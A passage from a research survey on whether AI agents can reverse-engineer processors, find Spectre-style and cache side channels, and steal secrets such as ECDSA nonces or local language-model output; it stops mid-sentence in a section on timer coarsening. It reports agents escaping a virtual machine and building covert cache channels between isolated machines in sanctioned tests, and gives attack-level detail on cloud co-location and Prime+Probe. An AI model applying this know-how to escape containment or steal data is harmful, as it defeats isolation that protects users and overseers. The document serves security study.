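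The agents attempted each question five times. Pass@1 is the share of all attempts that were right, and Pass@5 is the share of questions answered correctly at least once. On the C910, the agents got 65 of 80 attempts right (a Pass@1 of 81.3%) and answered 15 of the 16 questions correctly at least once (a Pass@5 of 93.8%). On the simulated processor, they got 83 of 100 attempts right (a Pass@1 of 83.0%) and answered every question correctly at least once (a Pass@5 of 100%).

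Pass@1 is the more useful figure here. A person testing Spectre demonstrations can see which one prints the planted secret, but someone studying an undocumented chip has no known answer to check the five reports against. Choosing the most common answer would not always work. When the agents had to determine how the simulated processor updates its store of branch targets, only one attempt in five was right.

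Most of the agents' failures on the C910 involved properties that matter a great deal to Spectre. All five attempts to measure the speculation window, the number of instructions the processor can run on a wrong guess, gave the wrong answer. The agents answered each of four questions about the size, indexing and updating of the branch predictors correctly in three of five attempts. Those five questions account for 13 of the 15 wrong attempts, and on the other 11 questions the agents were right in 53 of 55 attempts. The speculation window limits how much an attack can do before the processor detects the wrong guess. Earlier measurements on the C910 put it at about 7 instructions in one situation and about 60 in two others, so a wrong estimate could make an impossible attack look feasible or a feasible one look impossible.

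### Making agents rule out other explanations

While testing the system, Lyu and colleagues noticed that the Analyst tended to settle on one reading of the data and overlook the controls needed to exclude others. Similarly, the agents in uGen blamed a processor's defences for bugs in their own code. ProcReverser counters this tendency with a mandatory check, run by an ordinary program rather than another agent. Before an experiment runs, the Designer must register the candidate explanations, what each one predicts, and the threshold for deciding between them. The check then computes the comparisons from the raw measurements. If the data for a comparison is missing, the agents must collect it. The Analyst receives the evidence only when all the surviving explanations lead to the same answer.

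One of the questions was whether the simulated processor prefetches data, meaning it loads cache lines before the program needs them. This matters to an attacker because a prefetched line looks just like one that the victim used. The researchers had left prefetching off. The agents timed a program that took 6.91 cycles per line to read memory in order and 15.78 cycles per line in shuffled order. Prefetching would explain the gap, but so would other things, such as the extra work of translating scattered addresses.

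Without the check, the agents revised their program three times, found the gap again each time, and concluded that the processor prefetches. The repetitions only confirmed that the gap existed, which was never in doubt. With the check, the agents had to measure whether a line that the program had never touched was already in the cache, a step that was in their plan but missing from their program. The line was there in 3 of 200 trials after ordered reading and 2 of 200 after shuffled reading, and a second batch gave 2 and 3. The agents correctly reported that they had detected no prefetching.

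Lyu and colleagues also ran all the scored questions with a single agent doing every job, and with the check switched off. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes.

| Configuration | Pass@1, C910 | Pass@1, simulated | Programs run per attempt | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 17.5% | 18.0% | 75 | 3.3 million |
| One agent with check | 22.5% | 25.0% | 48 | 2.9 million |
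| Five agents | 68.8% | 72.0% | 40 | 13.1 million |
| Five agents with check | 81.3% | 83.0% | 23 | 12.9 million |

With five agents, the check raised the success rate by 12.5 percentage points on the C910 (95% confidence interval 6 to 21) and by 11 points on the simulated processor (4 to 18). It also cut the number of programs the agents ran by almost half, probably because they spent less time repairing experiments that could not have answered the question.

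Dividing the work among five agents made a much larger difference, but it also used about four times as many tokens, so the comparison slightly favors the five agents. Retrying does not seem to close the gap. Five attempts by the single agent without the check used 16.7 million tokens, more than one attempt by the five agents, yet it answered only 37.5% of the C910 questions correctly in any of them. This is better evidence for splitting up the work than uGen provided. Every configuration used the same model, and a stronger one might need less of this structure.

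### What the model could have remembered

During training, GLM-5.3-Flash may have seen the C910's design files or papers about the chip. Withholding the reference answers from the agents during the test does not rule this out, so a correct answer about the C910 could come partly from memory.

The agents are less likely to have relied on remembered figures for the simulated processor, because the researchers could change its settings. One setting was the size of the return stack, where a processor stores the address to which each function will return so that it can predict where to go next. The agents wrote a program that nested function calls deeper and deeper and timed the returns, which slow down once the calls outnumber the entries in the stack. The slowdown began at a depth of about 7.65 in one version of the processor and about 15.75 in another. The agents correctly answered 8 and 16,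 whereas a remembered figure could have matched only one version.

Some of the 20 questions are weaker tests than this because their answers follow from how gem5 works regardless of its settings, and gem5's source code is public. Measurements are also much less noisy in a simulator than on a chip running an operating system. The ideal test would use a real chip with an unpublished design and a trustworthy answer key, but it is hard to find one with both.

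The third processor in the study, SiFive's P550, is a commercial chip for which Lyu and colleagues had no answer key. The agents reached conclusions on 23 of the 26 questions, some of them partial, and reported insufficient evidence for the other three. Their case that the P550 prefetches is convincing. After a program had read memory in order, the next line was already in the cache about 77% of the time, against 4.4% after shuffled reading, and the pattern held in both directions. The other conclusions have had no such independent check. If the agents were wrong as often as on the C910, about four of the 23 conclusions would be wrong. The number may be lower, since some failures on the C910 might have been attempts that reached no conclusion.

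### From a property to an attack

Some of the C910's reference answers came from *Spectre on RISC-V Silicon* (2026), for which Gerlach, Bognar and colleagues tested every commercially available RISC-V processor that executes instructions out of order. They found that the C910, the related C920 and the P550 were all open to a range of Spectre attacks, though many people had thought these chips too simple to be vulnerable. They also built the first attack to read arbitrary operating system kernel memory on real RISC-V hardware. The attack reads 338 bytes per second on the C910, according to SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026). At that rate, an attacker who knows where a 32-byte key is can read it in about a tenth of a second, but reading a gigabyte of memory would take five weeks.

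ProcReverser's agents did nothing comparable. They found, for example, that instructions the P550 runs after a fault leave traces in its cache, which is one of the conditions for an attack. An attacker would still have to find code that touches a secret at the right moment, steer the processor into it and recover the secret from noisy timings. The researchers also chose all 26 questions with existing Spectre attacks in mind, so an entirely new kind of leak might not show up in any of the answers. ProcReverser falls somewhere between adaptation and discovery, because its agents found facts that nobody had told them but did not choose the questions.

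The answers are more immediately useful to defenders. RISC-V has no dedicated instruction for stopping speculation, so Gerlach and colleagues looked for existing instructions that happen to stop it. On the C910, only some of the instructions that control the order of memory accesses suppressed the leak. When ProcReverser's agents ran a similar test on the P550, all nine instructions they tried weakened the signal in the cache. A defence that relies on such side effects needs retesting on every chip, and agents seem well suited to that repetitive work.

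### Searching without a language model

A search for new leaks needs a rule for recognising them. Osiris, the blind search described earlier, counted as a leak any case in which one instruction changed how long another took.

Gras and colleagues took a narrower approach in 2020 with ABSynthe, which looks for contention channels. It measures how instructions slow each other down on a processor, then searches for the sequence that reveals most about a chosen target program. Contention was already a familiar effect, but ABSynthe found new combinations of instructions that exploit it, without any knowledge of the chip's execution units.

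Revizor, which Oleksenko and colleagues published in 2022, has a more general rule. It starts from a contract, a formal statement of what an observer is allowed to learn while a program runs. Lai, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Exploration of Speculative Execution Vulnerabilities*, give the definition. Take one program and two inputs, α and β. Let C be what the contract allows an observer to see and H what the observer can actually see through a side channel. The processor leaks if

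C(α) = C(β) but H(α) ≠ H(β).

The earlier Spectre example fits this definition. Under a contract that covers only correct execution, an observer should see the same thing whatever secret lies beyond the end of the table. If changing the secret changes the final state of the cache, the processor must have read something and later discarded the result. The test doesn't require knowing which part of the processor is responsible. Revizor looks for such mismatches using random programs and inputs, and has found known leaks, including Spectre, and some new variants.

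Random programs are a slow way to find leaks that need several instructions in the right order, and human researchers still have the better record. Weber, Thomas and colleagues observe in *TREVEX* (2026) that people found most transient execution attacks by hand. These attacks, such as Spectre, exploit instructions whose results the processor later discards. According to the paper, earlier automated tools either looked only for variants of known attacks or needed things outsiders often lack, such as the chip's design files or a ready-made contract. TREVEX is an attempt to do without both, and it too uses no language model.

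### Searching by trial and reward

Reinforcement learning is meant to make the search less random. A program takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. Researchers also call this program an agent, but it contains no language model and usually starts with no information about processors.

Lai and colleagues note that AutoCAT, which Luo and colleagues published in 2023, was the first system to apply reinforcement learning to microarchitectural attacks. It searches for sequences of cache accesses that reveal a victim's secret, without knowing the cache's structure, and earns a reward for guessing the secret correctly. It found a new cache attack that one common type of detector misses. It does not cover branch prediction, so it cannot find attacks like Spectre.

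Lai, Luo and colleagues extended the approach to speculative execution with SpecRL, which builds a program one instruction at a time on an AMD desktop processor. After adding each instruction, it observes the state of the cache, what the contract permits, how often the processor guessed wrong and how much work the processor discarded. SpecRL gets a very large reward for a breach of the contract and a smaller one for a wrong guess, with slightly more if the guess leaves a visible trace.

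SpecRL found a leak within seven minutes on average at every program size tested, from 10 to 150 instructions, while Revizor's time grew roughly exponentially as programs got longer. However, SpecRL could choose from only four types of instruction, or 40 instructions once their operands are counted. That still allows about 10¹⁶ programs of ten instructions, but x86 has thousands of instructions, and Lai and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning has historically struggled with so many choices. The leak SpecRL found was of the Spectre-v1 type, known since 2018. The smaller rewards also helped the system a good deal, because they encode the lesson from Spectre that a wrong guess is the first step towards a leak.

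Tol, Derya and Sunar (2025), in *μRL*, asked whether an AI agent could discover the next Spectre or Meltdown, a flaw from 2018 that let ordinary programs read the kernel's memory in Meltdown's case. They searched two Intel designs, Skylake-X and Raptor Lake, without access to confidential design details. The feedback came from how the processor behaved as it ran each sequence of instructions, including its internal event counts and traces in the cache. The search found sequences that leaked bytes in ways not previously reported. One mechanism involves floating-point errors that the program has told the processor to ignore, and another involves switching between two old families of x86 instructions.

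Of the three, this is the clearest case of a learning system discovering a leak. But the leak is in a program that the system itself wrote, and Tol and colleagues describe the results as initial.

A language model would bring knowledge from manuals, patents and earlier papers to the same search, which Osiris and μRL don't use. But those tools can try enormous numbers of sequences with little computation for each, whereas ProcReverser's agents ran about 23 programs per attempt and used nearly 13 million tokens to do it. An agent could combine these strengths by reading the literature, writing its own search program and interpreting the results. Current agents should be able to write such a program. Deciding which of its thousands of odd timings are worth a week of investigation is harder, and the habit of accepting the first explanation would do the most damage at that stage.

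### Language models that propose new channels

The closest work to that combination so far is outside microarchitecture. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SCAgent, a system that looks for side channels in iOS, the iPhone's operating system. An ordinary iPhone app cannot see what other apps are doing, but it can read general system statistics, such as how much memory is in use. Opening a particular app or website changes those statistics in a characteristic way.

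SCAgent first has an agent explore popular apps and pick out activities that people might want to keep private, such as planning a trip or recording health data. A proposer then reads the documentation and suggests statistics that could reveal each activity. A verifier checks whether the documentation supports each suggestion, whether an app with no special permissions could take the measurement, and whether the measurement differs when the activity takes place. The proposer receives a summary of the rejected ideas before it tries again. Xu and colleagues included the verifier because language models sometimes make up interfaces.

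The system found 39 previously unreported ways of measuring activity, spread over 24 system interfaces. Using old and new channels together, an attack could tell which of 100 apps was open with 98.1% accuracy, and which of 100 websites with 96.7%. This beat the best earlier attacks by only four percentage points for apps and three for websites. Without any of the channels known from previous iOS studies, accuracy was still 95.0% for apps and 90.1% for websites, compared with 1% for random guessing. Blocking the known channels would therefore have done little to protect users. The main tests used iOS 15 and 16, but on the much newer iOS 26.4.2 the attack still identified websites with 96.5% accuracy and apps with 82.0%, though the app result came from a much smaller dataset.

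This is discovery by any reasonable standard, and a language model played a central part in it. The setting was favourable to a language model because Apple documents the interfaces that apps may call, so a model can find candidates by reading, whereas nobody documents the side effects of a branch predictor. Xu and colleagues exclude attacks such as Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe, and they say that moving to microarchitectural channels would require new measurements, new models of noise and new rules for the verifier. Shared hardware may cause some of the effects that SCAgent observes, but the attacking app detects them only through the operating system.

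AutoMAD, another system built on language models, measures a different physical effect, power consumption. Neither system is evidence that a language model can discover a cache or Spectre leak.

### Leaks in source code

A leak can also be new because nobody has noticed it in a particular piece of software. The GnuPG version that multiplied only when a key bit was 1 had such a leak. Finding one requires no new knowledge of hardware. An agent has to follow the secret through the program and check whether it ever affects a branch, a memory address or the time an operation takes. Constant-time code is code in which the secret affects none of these.

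Early work with language models focused on repairing leaks. In 2023, Tol and Sunar presented ZeroLeak, which used models such as GPT-4 to rewrite leaky code. Conventional analysis tools located the leak beforehand and tested the new version afterwards, so the model didn't have to find leaks itself. This suited the models of the time, because a tool could reject a bad patch, whereas an expert would have had to check a false report of a leak.

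More recent systems also find leaks themselves. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, a blog post about flaws that an AI system discovered in OpenSSL, includes a timing side channel (CVE-2025-9231) in the code for SM2, a Chinese standard for digital signatures, on 64-bit Arm processors. The arithmetic gave correct results but took a varying amount of time, so in principle a remote observer could have worked out the private key from careful timing measurements. Nobody had described this leak to the system, and OpenSSL is among the most closely studied programs in the world.

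It is, however, a new example of a kind of leak that researchers have known about for decades, timing leaks in signature code. The post also does not report a recovered key. A remote attack that works "in principle" may be much harder in practice, because network delays can easily hide a small difference in computing time.

Reading source code also misses some of these leaks. A compiler may turn branchless source code into machine code that has a branch. Some processors finish certain operations sooner when the numbers are small, so identical code can be safe on one chip and leak on another. The SM2 flaw appeared only on one type of processor. An agent that can compile the program and time it on several machines would catch leaks that can't be found by reading the source, and the tools for this are much simpler than those for exploring an unknown branch predictor. Current agents will probably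 improve faster at this than at the other kinds of discovery considered here.

### Who found the processor flaws of 2026

Nobody appears to have credited a language-model agent with finding any of the processor flaws publicly disclosed in 2025 or 2026, though researchers announced several new ones in 2026. In August, the month of the RISC-V study, researchers at Germany's Helmholtz Center for Information Security announced LoongLeak, a cache leak in processors from the Chinese company Loongson. SC Media's *Loongson processors vulnerable to LoongLeak cache attack* (2026) reports that it can expose disk-encryption keys and password hashes, even from inside a virtual machine. The same month, two researchers at MIT got past Intel's and AMD's defences against Spectre by exploiting the brief interval between when the processor cleans up its predictions and when it uses them. Bada (2026) writes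 in *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET* that their attack read Linux's password file in 18 minutes. Kovacs (2026) reports in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* that in September the research group VUSec disclosed a Spectre variant affecting chips from all three companies.

The Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* describes a 2026 test in which agents, when asked, communicated between separate virtual machines through a shared processor cache. Security researchers had demonstrated that kind of covert channel long before, so the test is evidence that agents can use a known effect.

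Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw that an internal research model found in EDK II, the code on which most server firmware is based, by reading the source code alone. Agents have no equivalent text to read for the internals of most commercial processors. An agent looking for a hardware leak has to produce its own evidence by taking measurements, and much of that evidence will be noise.

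The missing credits are only weak evidence that agents have found no new leaks. Researchers may use language models to write test programs or sift measurements and still credit only themselves. Disclosure is also slow. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) reports that Google's AI system had flagged the same firmware flaw in May, months before it leaked to the public, and fixes for most servers were still pending in December. Processor faults can take longer to fix because software cannot always repair them. If an agent using a model released in the autumn of 2026 has found such a fault, the manufacturer could well be keeping it secret while it prepares a response.

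## Can agents steal secrets from a real target?

Stealing a secret from a real target doesn't require finding a new leak. In 2024, four researchers used Prime+Probe and a weakness in an old version of OpenSSL to read most of a secret number from a signing program on Google's cloud. The hard part was getting their own program onto the victim's physical machine, distinguishing the victim's activity from that of every other program there, and measuring while the victim was handling the secret. To get a working key, they would also have had to reconstruct it from incomplete and partly wrong measurements.

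A proof of concept can skip nearly all of this. For instance, uGen's Prime+Probe programs only had to detect a victim program that the same model had written. The work of human experts is a better guide to how hard a real theft would be for an agent.

### Getting onto the victim's machine

Cloud customers don't usually choose which physical machine runs their program, or who shares it, unless they pay for a dedicated host. The choice is especially hard to influence on function-as-a-service platforms, where customers upload small programs and the provider starts and stops copies as demand changes, picking a machine for each new copy.

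In *Everywhere All at Once*, Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2024) studied how Google's Cloud Run chooses which machines run a program. Google doesn't publish its rules, so the researchers first needed a way to tell whether two copies of a program were on the same machine. A sandboxed program could work out when its machine had last started up. Few machines start at exactly the same moment, so the start time and the processor model together served as a fingerprint. Using it, the researchers found that Cloud Run spreads a program over many machines when demand for it rises suddenly, which an attacker can cause.

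In three American data centres, the researchers' attacking program always shared a machine with at least one copy of the victim. It reached all or nearly all of the victim's copies in two of the data centres, and between 61% and 90% in the third, depending on the victim's account. The researchers counted at least 1,702 machines in the largest data centre and ran copies of their program on 904 of them at once, for an estimated $23. They told Google in August 2023, and Google treated the finding as a risk of abuse.

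Getting onto a victim's machine is no harder on Azure Functions, Microsoft's equivalent service. *Bit of a Close Talker* (2025) describes five attempts there, all of which put the attacker on at least one of the victim's machines. On average, the attacker was on 230 machines, 1.8 of which were running the victim. All the experiments together cost the attacker less than $25. Five successes in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 48%, but attempts are so cheap that a failure hardly matters.

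The Azure test was easier than a real attack in one respect. The researchers owned both accounts, and the victim ran the same fingerprinting program as the attacker, so they could compare the results. A real victim would not run that program, so the attacker would have to recognise the victim by its effect on the shared hardware.

### Finding one program among many

In a second study, the same four researchers took up the attack from that point. They assumed that attacker and victim already shared a Cloud Run machine (Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024, *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud*). The victim was a web service that signed messages with ECDSA, a widely used digital signature method. Its signing code came from OpenSSL 1.0.1e, a long-superseded version with a publicly known leak. The researchers controlled the victim, and the attacker could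 trigger a signature by sending it a request.

The main obstacle was noise from other activity on the machine. On Cloud Run, this activity touched a given set of the last-level cache 11.5 times per millisecond, about 40 times the rate of 0.29 on a quiet laboratory machine. Existing techniques worked no better between three and five in the morning than during the day, perhaps because Google runs fewer machines when demand falls and keeps each one busy.

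Before a Prime+Probe attacker can watch a cache set, it has to find a group of its own addresses that fill the set. Four versions of the best published methods succeeded at least 97% of the time on the quiet machine, but only 3% to 56% of the time on Cloud Run. The attacker might have to repeat this for every set in the cache, and the most common processor on Cloud Run had 57,344 sets. Zhao and colleagues estimated that the best of the four versions would need 14.6 hours to cover them all. Cloud Run cuts off a request after an hour at most, and some other platforms after 10 or 15 minutes.

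The researchers therefore designed new algorithms that prepared the whole cache in an average of 2.4 minutes, about 365 times as fast as the older published methods. Without this speedup, the attack could not have finished in time. An agent with only the older methods would have had to come up with a similar improvement, which is a research problem as well as a programming one.

The attacker then had to find which set the signing code was using. The signing code ran in a loop with a steady rhythm that the other programs did not share, so the researchers converted the access times into frequencies to look for that rhythm. In one example, the right set had a clear peak at the expected 0.41 million accesses per second, and a wrong one had none. Counting accesses did not work because the totals were too close. In the same example, the right set had 50 accesses in a ten-thousandth of a second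 and the wrong one had 48.

A small machine-learning classifier recognised the right set after training on 2,266 recordings of it and about 120,000 of other sets. In tests, it wrongly accepted only 0.01% of the other sets. At that rate, searching 57,344 sets could produce about six false alarms in each pass. The attacker could dismiss many of these because trying to read the secret from them would produce nonsense.

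Because the victim spent only about a quarter of its running time in the vulnerable code, the attacker could check the right cache set at the wrong moment and miss it, so it had to keep searching. When the attacker knew the code's position within a memory page, which it could learn from a public copy of the library, it had only 896 sets to check. It found the right one in 94.1% of attempts, after 6.1 seconds on average. When it had to search the whole cache, it succeeded in 73.9% of attempts and took about three minutes.

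### From measurements to a key

ECDSA creates a new random number, called a nonce, for every signature. The signer has to keep it secret, because the private key follows from it directly:

d = (s × k − h) / r, calculated modulo n.

Here d is the private key and k is the nonce. The attacker can know the other values: the signature (r, s), the digest h of the signed message, and the published constant n.

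The old OpenSSL code processed the nonce one bit at a time. It did the same amount of arithmetic for a 0 as for a 1, so the total running time didn't reveal the bits. But it used different cache lines for 0s and 1s, so the attacker could read the bits by watching one of those lines. The nonce had 571 bits, and each took about five microseconds to process.

Zhao and colleagues tried this attack on 52 pairs of attacker and victim, saw a signal in 47, and recorded ten signatures from each of those. The attack recovered a median of 81% of a nonce's bits and a mean of 68%, and about 3% of the recovered bits were wrong. Once the attacker was on the right machine, the whole process took 19 seconds on average.

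In the median case, the attacker has about 463 of the nonce's 571 bits, but about 14 of those are wrong and it doesn't know which. The formula needs the entire nonce, so the attacker can't yet compute the private key. It can't fill the gaps by measuring the same nonce again, because the next signature uses a different one. Mathematical methods exist for combining a few known bits from each of many signatures, but wrong bits make them harder to apply. If the errors are independent, any ten recovered bits have a 74% chance of all being right. Zhao and colleagues showed that most of a nonce leaks between customers of a public cloud, which is a serious result, but they cited these methods without carrying one out and did not recover a key.

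At this last stage, an agent could check a candidate private key against the matching public key, so it would know whether its calculation had worked. This would give it a clear goal, which it lacks while it is trying to tell a signal from noise.

Cloud companies have been slow to accept that such attacks are practical. According to Zhao and colleagues, Amazon's description of its cloud security explicitly ruled them out as impractical. Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2025) wrote in *From Colocation to Exfiltration* that providers still doubted that attackers could reach the victim's machine or overcome the noise. The two studies show that attackers can do both on Cloud Run. They don't show how many customers run code that leaks as badly as OpenSSL 1.0.1e.

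Cloud providers respond when researchers demonstrate a hardware leak on the providers' systems. Security Boulevard's *A New Security Threat to Public Clouds From Old Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes L1TF Reloaded, an attack that revived old processor flaws. Google paid the discoverers more than $150,000, the largest reward its cloud programme had given, and both Google and Amazon patched the software that runs their virtual machines.

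### Reading a language model's answers

Most software has not had the decades of scrutiny for side channels that encryption code has had. Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026), in *Detokenization Leaks*, attacked programs that people use to run language models on their own computers, often for privacy.

A language model produces its answer as a series of numbers, one for each token. A program on the main processor looks up each number in a table to find the matching text. The token determines which part of the table the program reads, so the cache activity depends on the model's output. The attacker in this study is an ordinary program on the same computer, such as a malicious plug-in for a text editor. It needs no special permissions, but it must run on the same physical core as the lookup and be able to send the model its own prompts beforehand.

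Each lookup ends almost immediately, and the next token is different, so the attacker has one chance to measure it. The programs don't share the table, so Flush+Reload can't be used on it directly. They do share the library code that performs the lookup, so the researchers used Flush+Reload on that code to detect when to measure. In 1.2 million trials, this detected 97.66% of lookups with no false alarms. They then used Prime+Probe on the core's first-level cache to estimate which part of the table the program had read.

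Each measurement gave only a faint indication of the token. The cache has 64 sets, and the two models in the study had vocabularies of about 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, so about 500 or 2,000 tokens share each set. A classifier that tried to name the token from a single measurement was right less than 1% of the time. The researchers instead sorted the measurements into 64 groups. A group number carries at most 6 bits of information, while identifying one token out of 32,000 takes about 15. They recovered the rest from regularities in language, by training another language model to turn a sequence of group numbers into the text most likely to have produced it.

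For complete answers to general chat questions, the reconstruction had the same meaning as the original in 57% to 87% of cases, depending on the computer, software and model. For medical questions, the range was 60% to 93%. The first 32 tokens of each answer were harder to reconstruct, and they are the only part that the researchers tested on newer hardware and on a live system. The live system was OpenClaw, a popular agent that people run on their own machines.

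| Openings of chat answers | Phi-3-mini (smaller vocabulary) | Llama-3 (larger vocabulary) |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 62% | 45% |
| Older laptop | 58% | 40% |
| Newer Intel processor | 38% | 32% |
| Live OpenClaw agent | 30% | Not tested |

The first three rows come from measurements that the researchers matched to existing texts. In the OpenClaw test, they collected measurements while the agent was answering, and the success rate was half that of the corresponding desktop test. Weiss and colleagues attribute the drop to irregular timing and imperfect alignment. Many laboratory attacks that nobody has tried on a live system would probably show a similar drop.

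The percentages are also somewhat inflated. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged whether each reconstruction meant the same as the original, and it accepted some poor matches. In one published example, the attack reconstructed an answer about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome as a sentence about cyanobacteria and fungi, and the model counted it as a success. Under a stricter measure, a similarity score of at least 0.9, the best result for chat openings was 45%. Some reconstructions matched the original word for word. An eavesdropper could learn a good deal from this attack over time but could not rely on any single reconstructed sentence.

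Passwords and keys would be much harder to recover than prose. A random string has no grammar or topic from which an attacker could infer what the cache doesn't show, so the attacker would have to guess at least 9 bits per token. Weiss and colleagues mention an earlier attack, by Adiletta and Sunar, that partly recovered keys for online services from a model's output. That attack had more direct access to the model's data but needed an unusual memory configuration.

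The attacker also has to start again whenever the model's server restarts, because the table moves to a different place in memory. Collecting enough examples took 250 conspicuous prompts and about six minutes, or some 7,650 ordinary ones and three hours. Training the model that reconstructs the openings took up to six hours on a powerful graphics card, and training the one for the rest of the answer took up to four days.

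### What agents have managed so far

As of early December 2026, no published work appears to show an agent stealing a key or a user's data from an unwitting victim through a microarchitectural channel, though a few results come close.

*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes how an engineer at the security company asked GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model, to break out of a virtual machine on his own computer and read a file. The agent noticed that he had switched off the processor's defences, and it tried to use hardware bugs to read the computer's memory, but the attack it built was too unreliable. It went back to looking for software flaws, found several that nobody had reported, and used them to escape.

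This is the closest thing to an attempted theft, and it failed even though the defences were off and the agent had hours to work. It was a single attempt, described in half a sentence of the original account. We don't know how long the agent spent on it, or whether it would have succeeded if it had had no easier option.

*ExploitGym* (2026), which tests whether agents can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, contains another hint. The researchers repeated the successful attacks with normal defences switched on, and 12 attacks on the operating system's kernel still worked. Some agents got past KASLR, the defence that hides the kernel's location, through what the paper calls "side-channel leaks". The paper doesn't say how many agents did this or whether the leaks came from the processor. Even if they did, finding the kernel is easier than reading somebody's data, because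 the kernel can only be in a limited number of places and an attacker who guesses wrong soon finds out when the rest of the attack fails.

In *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026), OpenAI reported that agents it had asked to test its research environment found hardware side channels between supposedly isolated machines. Cooperating programs can pass data through such channels more easily than an attacker can steal secrets from an unwitting victim.

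### Too hard, or not yet tried?

One explanation for the missing case is that agents cannot steal secrets from a real target. The failed attempt at Trail of Bits supports this explanation, as does Dipta and colleagues' finding that no model wrote a working Prime+Probe attack without reference documents.

Results on ordinary software attacks suggest that agents would find it harder to exploit a flaw than to trigger it. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) gave agents 45 tasks based on 40 known vulnerabilities in Windows and Linux. They could often trigger the flaw and crash the system, but they failed to turn the crash into controlled access, such as reading a chosen piece of memory. In *ExploitGym*, the two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded on 22 and 12 of 193 kernel tasks with defences off. The paper attributes the low numbers partly to interference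 from other programs, events whose timing the attacker cannot control, and very little feedback after a failure. A cache attack in a public cloud has all three problems. Two other models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, often gave up early because they judged a flaw impossible to exploit.

The other explanation is that hardly anyone has tried, or that those who have tried haven't published. Neither benchmark measures this skill. *ExploitGym* counts a success only if the agent uses the assigned flaw to run its own code on the target, so an agent that read the secret through the cache would get no credit. Independent researchers may also have trouble running the experiment. With OpenAI's standard safety filters on, GPT-5.5 was stopped before taking any action in 88% of *ExploitGym* tasks and made no progress in the rest. The benchmark's main results depended on special access for approved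 security researchers.

Criminals have less reason than researchers to try a side-channel attack. An agent that can find an unknown flaw in a virtual machine's software gets full control of the computer, whereas the cache attack on Cloud Run yields only part of a nonce. On the engineer's machine, GPT 5.6-Cyber also pursued a software flaw rather than a side channel. As long as agents can find software flaws this easily, few thefts will need a side channel, even if agents are able to exploit one.

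The second explanation seems stronger. A single failed attempt is very little evidence of inability, and several steps that were hard for Zhao and colleagues in 2024 would be easier for an agent now. Getting onto the victim's machine took ordinary cloud programming and about $25. The researchers have published their code for both studies. Training a classifier to recognise a rhythm in noisy data is routine for current agents. An agent could also rehearse by running its own copy of the victim's software on the same cloud with a secret it already knows, which would give it the feedback it lacks when attacking the real victim.

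A fair test would repeat the Cloud Run experiment with an agent in place of the researchers, on accounts the testers own. With the published code and the same type of processor, a good agent of late 2026 would probably recover part of a nonce. It would be much less likely to do so on a processor with a different cache design, where it would have to adapt the algorithms and judge for itself whether a weak signal was real.

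Neither result would measure how many real victims are exposed. Careful programmers write constant-time code, which avoids the leak that Zhao and colleagues used. The software that Weiss and colleagues attacked is a more worrying target because it is current, it leaks in its normal configuration, and many people have installed it to keep their conversations private.

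## How much does removing precise timers help?

Removing precise timers slows most side-channel attacks and stops a few, but it rarely stops an attacker who can make the victim leak the same secret many times. Native programs can usually read a clock precise enough to tell a cache hit from a miss. Sandbox owners can provide a less precise clock, as browser makers have done since 2015, or one that doesn't advance while a program runs, as Cloudflare has done.

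### Coarser clocks and jitter

A clock's resolution is the smallest step by which its reading can change. Coarsening makes that step bigger, usually by rounding. If a browser rounds the time down to a multiple of 100 microseconds, a program that reads the clock just before and just after a cache access will almost always get the same number twice. But the rounded clock still ticks at regular moments, so a program can get more information from each measurement by lining it up with a tick. Jitter counters this by moving each tick by a random amount, so that a program can't predict when the tick will come.

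Browsers began coarsening their clocks before Spectre. An advisory from Mozilla (2015) describes an attack by Oren and colleagues at Columbia University, in which a hostile web page tracked activity in the last-level cache while the user browsed other sites. The attack relied on a browser clock with nanosecond resolution, which Chrome and Firefox then coarsened to 5 microseconds. Chrome was already degrading its clock to discourage timing attacks when Kocher and colleagues wrote their JavaScript version of Spectre, but they still obtained a timer precise enough for the attack.

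Spectre made the problem more urgent, because a web page could now try to read other data held in the same browser process. In January 2018 WebKit, the project behind Safari's browser engine, coarsened its clocks to 1 millisecond. It also disabled a JavaScript feature that lets parallel threads share memory, because shared memory can be used to build a precise timer. Firefox first coarsened its clock from 5 microseconds to 20 (Mozilla, *Reduce precision of performance.now() to 20us*). Within months Aleph Security (2018) reported that coarsening and jitter had seriously slowed its browser attack but had not prevented it.

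Browser makers still disagree about which timer resolution is safe. The web standard, W3C's *High Resolution Time* (2026), sets a resolution of 100 microseconds or coarser and lets each browser decide whether to add jitter. It allows 5 microseconds for pages that have opted into isolation from other sites' content, because less of that content is exposed to them. Chrome uses the same two figures, according to Chrome for Developers' *Aligning timers with cross origin isolation restrictions*. MDN, a web developer reference, gives 1 millisecond as Firefox's default, in an entry whose examples date from 2018. A WebKit developer wrote in 2021 that the project's own research had found 100 microseconds too precise to stop Spectre, but declined to explain how an attack would work.

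### How many repetitions a coarse clock costs

To roughly estimate what an attacker loses, suppose a processor runs at 3 billion cycles per second, a cache hit takes 80 cycles (27 nanoseconds) and a miss takes 250 (83 nanoseconds). Suppose also that the only available clock ticks every 100 microseconds (100,000 nanoseconds). If an access starts at a random moment relative to the ticks, the chance that a tick occurs during it is its length divided by the interval between ticks, which is p₁ = 0.000267 for a hit and p₂ = 0.000833 for a miss.

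Almost every measurement therefore shows no time passing at all. But a miss catches a tick about three times as often as a hit, so an attacker who repeats the measurement can count ticks. To find out whether an unknown access is a hit or a miss, the attacker times it n times, times a known hit n times, and compares the two counts. The number needed is about

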